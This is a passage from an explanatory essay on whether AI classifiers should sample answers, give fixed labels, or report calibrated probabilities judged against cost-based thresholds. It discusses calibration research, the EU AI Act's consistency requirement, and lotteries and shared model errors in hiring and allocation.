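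The contradictions matter most when someone checks a decision. Suppose a user appeals the removal of the post, and the platform reruns the sampled classifier to decide the appeal. The appeal succeeds 40% of the time, even though nothing about the case has changed. The user could instead post the same text three times, with a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that at least one copy stays up.

An auditor who reruns 1,000 decisions on such posts will find that about 480 differ from the platform's records. The auditor can't tell from the mismatches alone whether somebody altered the records, the provider changed the model, or the classifier drew a different answer. If the classifier always gives the same answer, any mismatch is a reason to investigate. A platform that samples answers can record each random draw so that the auditor can reproduce every decision, but two users who posted the same insult can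 still receive different rulings.

A developer can also make sampled answers repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. But this doesn't improve average accuracy, just as choosing one employee at random doesn't lower the insurer's average error. Averaged over possible seeds, the classifier is still right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always picks the more likely label.

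However, picking the more likely label doesn't make the model more certain of it. In *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe a health app that suggests exercises to a patient recovering from surgery, and warn that inconsistent advice could undo the patient's progress. They still consider forced determinism "not ideal", partly because users' preferences vary. They would rather reduce a model's uncertainty by adding relevant information to the prompt than mask it by changing the temperature. They prove that this works for an idealised model that has learned perfectly how to interpret prompts, and they found the same in experiments with real models, although adding material on a different subject could increase the uncertainty.

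For example, if the preceding conversation raised the probability for the harassment post from 60% to 95%, two sampled runs would disagree less than 10% of the time.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Supporters of fixed answers sometimes cite the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

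The words "in those respects" tie consistency to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the article does not require identical inputs to receive identical outputs. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that neither the Act nor the prevailing technical standards define consistency, and that evaluators usually measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness scores over time. Llama-3-8B-instruct, the small model whose score stayed steady while many of its answers changed, would look consistent on that measure.

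A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading. Paragraph 4 of the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and contradictory rulings on one case might count as inconsistencies. Recital 74, also on the European Commission's site, mentions performing consistently before accuracy and robustness, which leaves room for a broader meaning, although recitals only guide interpretation and don't create duties. But requiring resilience to inconsistencies is weaker than requiring their absence, and the phrase "as possible" weakens the requirement further.

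Writers on the Act have not settled the matter. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that its robustness provisions are still too loosely specified. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for companies that use language models in hiring, treats consistency as sustaining appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's life. Companies that follow it must explain which technical measures sustain those levels, and how the limits of their checks, such as how often they run them, affect the result. A company could do this for a classifier that samples its answers, but it would also have to declare the classifier's accuracy in the instructions for use, and sampling lowers that accuracy.

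None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses are listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its original date was 2 August 2026. Annex III also covers the triage of emergency patients, but not the moderation of social-media posts. A system on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for those authorities comply by 2 August 2030.

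### When the fixed answer is wrong

The main objection to a fixed answer is that, when it is wrong, it harms the same people every time. Suppose members of one community use a certain phrase as friendly teasing, and the classifier gives every post with that phrase a 60% chance of being harassment. If it always picks the likelier label, the platform removes all of these posts. If it samples, 40% of them stay up. Across all posts scored at 60%, sampling is correct less often (52% of the time, compared with 60%), but it does better for this community, and the overall figures don't show whom the errors affect.

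Defenders of fixed answers reply that people can find and correct a stable error. Anyone who knows that a scale always reads four pounds low can add four pounds, but no fixed adjustment works if the error varies. When the platform removes every post with the phrase, the complaints all describe the same mistake. A moderator who tests one such post will see the error on the first run, whereas three runs of the sampled classifier would all fail to show it about 6% of the time (0.4³). After correcting the classifier, the platform can also find the earlier removals and reverse them together.

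The reply holds only if somebody can recognise the error, which a noise audit won't reveal. Measuring bias requires the right answers, and Kahneman and his co-authors point out that organisations often get these late or never. Loan officers may wait years to learn how an approved loan turned out, and they almost never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Users whose posts disappear know it and can complain, so the reply is stronger for content moderation than for lending.

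Correcting a language model is also harder than adding four pounds. When a developer adds an instruction about the phrase, the prompt changes for every other post, and some of their labels may change too, so the developer has to rerun a set of old cases after each correction. And if many institutions use the same model, each may refuse a person the model misjudges until that institution corrects it.

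Another objection is that some institutions need room for interpretation. *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* (Elliott, 2025) describes a tension between the public sector's need for repeatable decisions and the varied circumstances in which it makes them. Some legal terms, for example, are deliberately vague so that judges can consider context and changing norms. A fixed classifier can also respond to context that is included in its input, because it only has to repeat its answer when the whole input is the same. Kahneman and his co-authors would also let managers override an algorithm in clear-cut cases.

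In Elliott's preliminary tests on questions from two American court cases, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, tended to apply rules literally and gave less weight to context than judges often do. Despite this literalism, it occasionally gave different answers to the same prompt.

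## The case for reporting a probability and deciding by a fixed rule

On the third view, a system can express doubt and still give the same answer every time, because the classifier reports a probability and a separate, fixed rule turns it into an action. If the platform removes posts rated 50% or above, it will always remove the harassment post, which the classifier rates at 60% on every run, and it will treat an identical post from another user the same way. The platform also has a record that the case was close, and it can later move the cut-off without retraining the model.

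Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain how a reported probability can help users find a model's errors. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, but if one is less confident about the 10% it gets wrong, its users can pick out those cases and check them. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so much of the research concerns whether they are.

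### Measuring calibration

Suppose a platform's appeals panel rules on 1,000 posts. To test the classifier's calibration, the platform sorts the posts by the probability of a violation that the classifier reported. It then checks whether, for example, the panel found violations in about 60% of the posts given a 60% probability.

| Reported probability | Posts | Violations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
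| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 0 points |
| 60% | 300 | 150 (50%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 200 | 140 (70%) | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of posts in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 7 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.07. Real classifiers report many different probabilities, and the result depends partly on how researchers group them, because overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel out. Most studies of language models apply the same calculation to the gap between the model's confidence in its own answers and the share that were correct.

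A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. In the table, 340 of the 1,000 posts broke the rule, so a classifier that reported 34% for every post would have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't tell violations from other posts. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, with a violation counting as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower scores are better. The classifier in the table scores 0.173, and the one that always reports 34% scores 0.224.

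Another common measure, AUROC, depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A decision rule with a numerical cut-off also needs accurate probabilities, which AUROC doesn't measure, since a model that overstates every probability by the same amount has the same AUROC as an accurate one.

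### Votes and outcomes are different targets

When a rule uses a probability to make a decision, it matters whether that probability predicts nurses' votes or illness. Suppose 60% of nurses would call a patient urgent, but only 20% of such patients turn out to be seriously ill. A rule that weighs the harm of missed illnesses has to use the 20%.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises Baan and colleagues for treating the share of annotators who choose a label as the right probability by definition. If 101 reviewers each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so a vote share of about 60% greatly understates the chance that the majority answer is correct. If the reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them doesn't help, so the relation between votes and truth varies by subject. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing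 Aggregators* (2026) describes how to measure this relation by taking the questions on which the leading option got 60% of the votes and checking whether that option is correct 60% of the time.

The platform can choose a definite event to predict even for a harassment rule, where there may be no outcome apart from people's judgments. For example, it could predict whether its appeals panel would uphold a removal.

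### Where the threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the case costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, because a false alarm happens only if the case is negative. Leaving it alone costs p × C_fn. Flagging is at least as cheap when:

(1 − p) × C_fp ≤ p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

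p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that the formula fails to control errors when the probabilities are poorly calibrated or overconfident.

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the rule is to pick the more likely label. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a hospital that weighs errors this way has 1,000 patients, each with a 20% chance of serious illness.

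| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Flag 20% at random | 160 | 160 | 1,600 |

Since 20% is above the threshold, the rule flags everyone. Picking the likelier label flags no one and costs more than twice as much, although it labels 80% of the patients correctly. A classifier that samples its answer in proportion to the probability flags about 200 patients, who are no more likely to be ill than the rest. Any random choice between flagging and not flagging has an expected cost between 800 and 1,800, so none improves on flagging everyone.

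### Passing a case to a person

Abstention means declining to decide a case and passing it to a person or a further check. The classic version is the reject rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. When all errors are equally bad, the rule accepts the most likely category only if its probability is high enough that the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the loss from a referral.

In the hospital example, suppose a nurse's review costs 0.5 per patient and always gives the right answer. Reviewing all 1,000 patients costs 500, compared with 800 for flagging them all. For a single patient, review is best when both alternatives cost more than 0.5. Leaving the patient alone costs 9p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 5.6%. Flagging costs 1 − p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is below 50%. The hospital should therefore leave patients below 5.6% alone, review those between 5.6% and 50%, and flag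 those above 50%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives a general formula for the two cut-offs, which are 5% and 80% in its heart-failure example.

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the nurse misses a tenth of the serious cases, reviewing everyone costs 680. If she misses a fifth, it costs 860, and flagging everyone becomes cheaper again.

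Abstention also saves no work if the classifier's confidence is uninformative. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) set penalties of 0 for a correctly routed support ticket, 1 for a referral to a person and 5 for a mistake, so a ticket should be routed automatically only if confidence is at least 80%. In seven set-ups that simply prompted a language model, this rule referred every ticket, which prevented routing errors but left people to handle all the tickets. For four classifiers trained on the task, cut-offs chosen using labelled data reduced the penalty.

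### How well calibrated current models are

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, though the best recent ones do so much less. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state probabilities for their answers to several kinds of question. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time.

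The error in the models' probabilities depended on how hard the question was. In one test, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models gave a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy questions, such as science trivia, most models were underconfident. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore average out to almost zero, and applying a single downward correction to every probability would increase the error on easy questions.

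Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on the same life-expectancy test, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The chat group included older and much smaller models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was the worst at 0.367, so a recent release date is no guarantee. These scores also reward accuracy, so they are not a pure measure of calibration.

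Platforms most want to automate decisions when a model reports high confidence, but that can be the least reliable part of the scale. On tasks that asked models to fill gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and more for the other models. For almost all of them, the largest gaps were in the answers they gave with the most confidence. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 at the highest confidence level.

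Some models can usefully rank even very hard problems by how likely they are to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. The ranking would help a mathematician decide which conjectures to try first, but the AUROC doesn't show that the model settles 70% of the conjectures to which it assigns a 70% probability.

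None of these tests used disputed moderation cases, and model developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A platform that wants to use a threshold has to measure calibration on its own labelled cases.

### Why training for good answers distorts confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, which tends to give it fairly well-calibrated probabilities for the next word. Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented that preference training harms calibration.

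Rewarding a model for right answers can push it to always give the most likely answer. Suppose "Yes" is the right answer to 60% of a group of indistinguishable questions, and the model answers "Yes" with probability q. If it earns 1 point for each right answer, its expected score per question is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This score is highest when q is 100%, whereas the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training is lowest when q is 60%.

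*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised training on the correct labels gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a similar explanation, "preference collapse", in which a model optimised for human preferences puts too much probability on one answer and too little on others that may be correct.

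Some remedies work on the finished model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends a model with its version from before this later training, and reports that some blends recover part of the lost calibration while remaining highly accurate. Another remedy is to ask the model to state a probability, which can be more reliable than its internal scores after preference training, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

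### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

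The choice of penalty matters because the logarithmic penalty from ordinary training can favor nonsense on open-ended questions. With that penalty, the 60% answer would score 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, while obvious nonsense given with 0% confidence would score zero.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it. When they trained on mathematics instead, a version of RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10.

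Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison on three small models and found smaller gains in mathematics.

| Model | Maths accuracy (ordinary → RLCR) | ECE on maths | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |

Lee and Lee had an interest in showing the limits of RLCR because they were proposing a rival method, but their results still show better calibration with RLCR than with ordinary training. Their own method also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the method penalises any gap between that confidence and the confidence in the answer, and when the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. This reduced the error on other subjects to between 0.16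 and 0.19. An average gap of 16 points is still too large for a rule with a cut-off at 10%.

### Correcting probabilities after training

Most platforms can't retrain a commercial model, but they can correct its output. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a constant. Baan and colleagues tried it on RoBERTa, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than techniques applied during training. A developer collects cases with known outcomes and picks the constant that makes the probabilities fit them best. A constant of 2, for example, turns a reported probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 75% (3 to 1).

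The correction never changes which label is more likely or how the cases rank, but it can change the decision, because the rule compares the probability with a fixed number. However, one constant can't correct every pattern of error. In the 1,000-post example, the reported 90% was too high and the reported 10% was right, but a constant of 2 would turn that 10% into 25%. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a rising step-shaped curve from reported to observed probabilities. In the study of support tickets, it corrected the average level of confidence but didn't consistently improve the ranking.

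Temperature scaling needs internal scores, which providers of the strongest commercial models often withhold. A developer can instead convert stated probabilities to odds and apply the same formula, but must then account for the fact that models tend to output only a few different numbers.

### Models prefer round numbers

In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for probabilities on 11 classification datasets. Each model used only 16 to 23 different values across all the cases, and most ended in 0 or 5. One model's internal scores, from a version of Qwen, gave 41,671 different values. The researchers suggest that models learn to give round numbers from people, who prefer them.

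This makes it hard to hit a precision target. Suppose a platform wants 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the posts it removes really break the rule. If removing posts scored 90% or higher gives 92% precision, and removing only those scored 95% or higher gives 98%, the platform has no setting in between. It must either miss its target or leave up violations it could have removed.

More detailed instructions, which told Qwen to extract numerical features and combine them with a weighted formula, raised the number of different values from 28 to 179 but lowered AUROC from 0.792 to 0.663.

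The proposed remedy adds small random amounts to the stated probabilities. In the simplest version, the amounts are too small to change the order of cases with different stated probabilities, so they only separate ties. A more elaborate version trains a small neural network on labelled cases to correct the probabilities and choose the amount of noise. On the combined datasets, this version used two model calls per case and raised the number of different values from 15 to 20,607. The largest gap between achievable precision levels shrank from about 8 points to under 2. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes, rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Averaging 20 stated probabilities for each case did almost as well, at 0.78, but needed ten times as many calls.

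The noise contains no information about the post. If 100 posts are tied at 90%, which ones are removed is random, and a second run may remove different ones. A platform that wants repeatable decisions would have to compute the noise from the text of the post, so that identical posts get the same amount.

Newer models vary in how often they round. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, 100% of GPT-4o's answers were round numbers. Of two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded only 18% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8%.

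### Keeping the rule outside the model

Telling a model the penalty for each error may not remove the need for a separate decision rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

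The researchers then applied the correct threshold themselves to the models' stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on a very hard set of exam questions with high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Yet every model still scored below zero, the score for refusing every question, because the models were overconfident. Applying a fixed rule doesn't filter out a wrong answer to which the model assigns 95% confidence.

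*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, an open model, abstained more often when its confidence was low and when the prompt set a higher confidence threshold for answering. But the model gave its confidence too little weight, so a 1-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Software that directly compares the confidence with the threshold doesn't have this problem, and an auditor can check it.

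### Subgroups, changing data and the choice of costs

A classifier can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for a particular group. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability of breaking a rule to each of 100 posts, 50 from each of two communities, and 30% of the first community's posts and 90% of the second's break the rule. Overall, 60% are violations, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off at 50%, the platform removes all 100 posts, and 70% of its removals in the first community are mistakes.

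The platform can respond by measuring calibration within each group and, where calibration is poor, correcting the model or giving it more context. Multicalibration is a demanding form of this that covers many overlapping groups at once. To check a group, the platform has to think of it first and have labelled cases from it. Even with 100 labelled posts from the first community, the standard error of that 30% is about 4.6 percentage points.

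A classifier can also lose its calibration when the data change. If the only change is in how common violations are, the platform can correct for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that with calibrated probabilities, users know how to move the threshold when the balance of classes or the ratio of costs changes. Suppose the share of violations rises from 20% to 50% during a harassment campaign. The overall odds of a violation rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the odds for each post are four times what the classifier reports. A post scored at 20% now has a 50% chance of being a violation, and a threshold of 10% on the true probability corresponds to about 2.7% on the old scale. This correction works only if violating posts look the same as before. When users invent new insults, the platform needs new labels, and it should keep sending a random sample of posts to reviewers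 to detect such changes.

The last objection is that someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Defenders of thresholds reply that every policy implies such a judgment, even if nobody states it. A platform that picks the more likely label treats the two errors as equally bad. One that removes posts only when the probability of a violation is at least 90% treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation.

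People also don't need to agree on exactly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For a case at 20%, flagging is better whenever a miss is more than four times as bad, so someone who says five and someone who says fifty would both flag it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which concerns whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence, evaluates its policies at seven such ratios from 0.1 to 9, chosen in advance. The corresponding thresholds run from 91% down to 10%, so readers who disagree about the ratio can look up the result for their own.

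For the harassment post, though, a wrongful removal harms the post's author, while a miss harms the target. The formula shows what follows from a given ratio of these harms, but the platform still has to justify that ratio to both people.

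## The case for random choice in some decisions

A fixed threshold treats identical cases identically, which is an advantage when one institution uses it. But if every employer in a city buys the same screening system, its mistakes affect the same people at every employer. Supporters of random choice want to break this pattern by deciding some cases by lottery, with odds chosen in advance. Creel and Hellman (2022) make this argument for hiring and lending in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*.

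### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

People who call a decision arbitrary may mean that it was unpredictable, that it followed no rule, or that it made no sense. Creel, a philosopher, and Hellman, a legal scholar, focus on the third complaint. Algorithms follow rules, so the second does not apply to them. Unpredictability can wrong applicants who relied on an employer's announced criteria, but the wrong is then a broken promise. Creel and Hellman judge whether a lender's decisions make sense by the lender's own purposes, because a lender usually has no duty to lend for the benefit of the public or the borrower. On their definition, a lender decides arbitrarily if the available evidence suggests that its selection method serves its own aims badly over many cases. One mistake does not make a method arbitrary, since every method makes some mistakes.

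Arbitrary decisions in this sense need not wrong anyone. Suppose a manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. She will miss good candidates, and her firm will suffer. But to claim that she wronged him, a rejected candidate would have to argue that she owed it to him to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think she did. They also see no wrong in her treating two equally good candidates differently, because the two are alike only in relation to her aim of hiring good staff. Kahneman, by contrast, considered this kind of inconsistency unfair.

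Creel and Hellman still object to some bad methods of making decisions. For example, a manager who rejects people because of their race wrongs them even if the policy benefits her firm. Criminal courts also owe defendants accuracy, whether or not employers owe it to applicants.

### The same rejection everywhere

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's screening system wrongly rejects 10% of them. If all ten use the same system, every employer rejects the same 100 people. If the employers use ten equally accurate systems that make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

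The employers make 1,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. With independent systems, these are spread across about 650 people, most of whom get only one or two. An audit of any single employer would not reveal this difference, because its error rate is the same either way.

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary method becomes a moral problem because of this repetition. Someone who can't get a job or a loan anywhere loses much of her control over her life, and a harm that serious needs a justification. A screening system has some justification if it serves the employers' aims, though perhaps not enough, and none if it doesn't. The concern grows with the number of institutions that share the system and the importance of the opportunity.

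Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem if their systems learned from the same data. If the few graduates of Williams College in a shared dataset happened to be bad employees, several systems might learn to reject every Williams graduate. Creel and Hellman want governments to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector. But they also recommend random classifier ensembles, in which an institution keeps several good classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

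In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One classifier picks all of the ten except Juan, and another picks all except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the classifier that misses Juan, he never gets an interview. If ten employers each choose one of the two at random, the chance that all ten reject him is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and no employer loses any accuracy. This only works if the employers choose independently. It also can't help an applicant whom every classifier rejects, so its value depends on how much the available models differ in their mistakes.

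### How far models share their errors

The best evidence from real hiring concerns an older kind of algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had scored all the applicants on how they played a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The researchers also calculated how applicants would have fared in positions they hadn't applied for. Applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the rate of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers didn't test whether the games predict good work, so nobody knows how many of these rejections were mistakes.

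Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

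Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each chose that quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none, though some of them were a poor fit for the job and were correctly rejected.

Later stages of training may increase the overlap. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models choose which of two invented applicants to interview. The rate at which the models jointly excluded applicants rose from 5.6% for their base versions, which had only learned to predict text, to 17.3% for the finished versions. Part of the increase probably reflects better judgment, since the finished models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6%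 less likely to call back older applicants, and the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1, so ordinary sampling did not prevent the exclusion.

Models can make the same errors without having the same flaws, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard, both models would be wrong on 9% of them. But if each model gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half, both will be wrong on about 15%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement on the leaderboard that produced the 60% figure. On a second leaderboard, with more varied models, some excess remained and seemed to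 be related to the models' developers and families. However, if all the models in a comparison share a blind spot, this method hides it by classifying the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether difficulty or a shared blind spot explained the agreement on the first leaderboard.

Shared judgments can also benefit some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm fills one job, and the people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model. This was because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from, so applicants without an offer did not benefit.

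### Broome on claims and lotteries

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that a lottery can be fairer than a fixed ranking even when only one institution is deciding. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, whose *Selecting people randomly* (1984) examines when fairness requires random selection.

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good if she is owed it as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients, alike in every relevant respect, need the same kidney. Broome argues that simply picking one overrides the other's equally strong claim, even though either choice produces the same total benefit. A lottery gives the other patient a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim, which is the next best thing to the kidney itself. Broome also finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should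 have no chance at all, so he proposes a weighted lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

Broome thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he also holds that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get nothing. The reason to hand out the kidney at all must therefore be something other than fairness. In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014), Lazenby argues that the fairness of a lottery should never outweigh fairness in who actually gets the good, which would limit lotteries to breaking ties.

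Jain and colleagues also argue that models can only estimate people's claims. In a census dataset that researchers often use to predict income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as at least one person with a high income and at least one with a low income. A strict ranking of such people is more precise than the data justify.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a job centre has two training places for four people. As in one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the places are meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, so the strength of each person's claim is their chance of staying unemployed that long without training.

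The weighted lottery draws one person at a time. Each person's chance in a draw is her claim divided by the total claims of everyone still waiting. The four claims add up to 2.0, so Ana, whose claim is 0.8, has a 40% chance in the first draw. If Ben wins that draw, the remaining claims add up to 1.4 and Ana's chance in the second is 57%. Over all possible orders, she has a 72% chance of getting a place.

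Jain and colleagues also describe a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off. Here Ana gets one place outright, and Ben and Carla enter a weighted draw for the other.

| | Claim | Fixed ranking | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 100% | 61% | 60% |
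| Carla | 0.4 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| Dev | 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Places going to people who would stay unemployed | | 70% | 58% | 66% |

The full lottery gives everyone a chance but wastes more places. The partial lottery loses only four percentage points, though Dev again has no chance.

The loss of accuracy was smaller in real data on Swiss job-seekers from 2003. When Jain and colleagues gave places to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the places went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year. Assigning half the places by lottery among people close to the cut-off lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

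They also used disagreement between models to decide who should enter the lottery. They trained 11 models of the same type on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11. Anyone ranked there by only some of the models entered a lottery, with odds based on how many. With one standard type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places, and performance fell by only 0.2 points.

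### A designed lottery and a sampled answer

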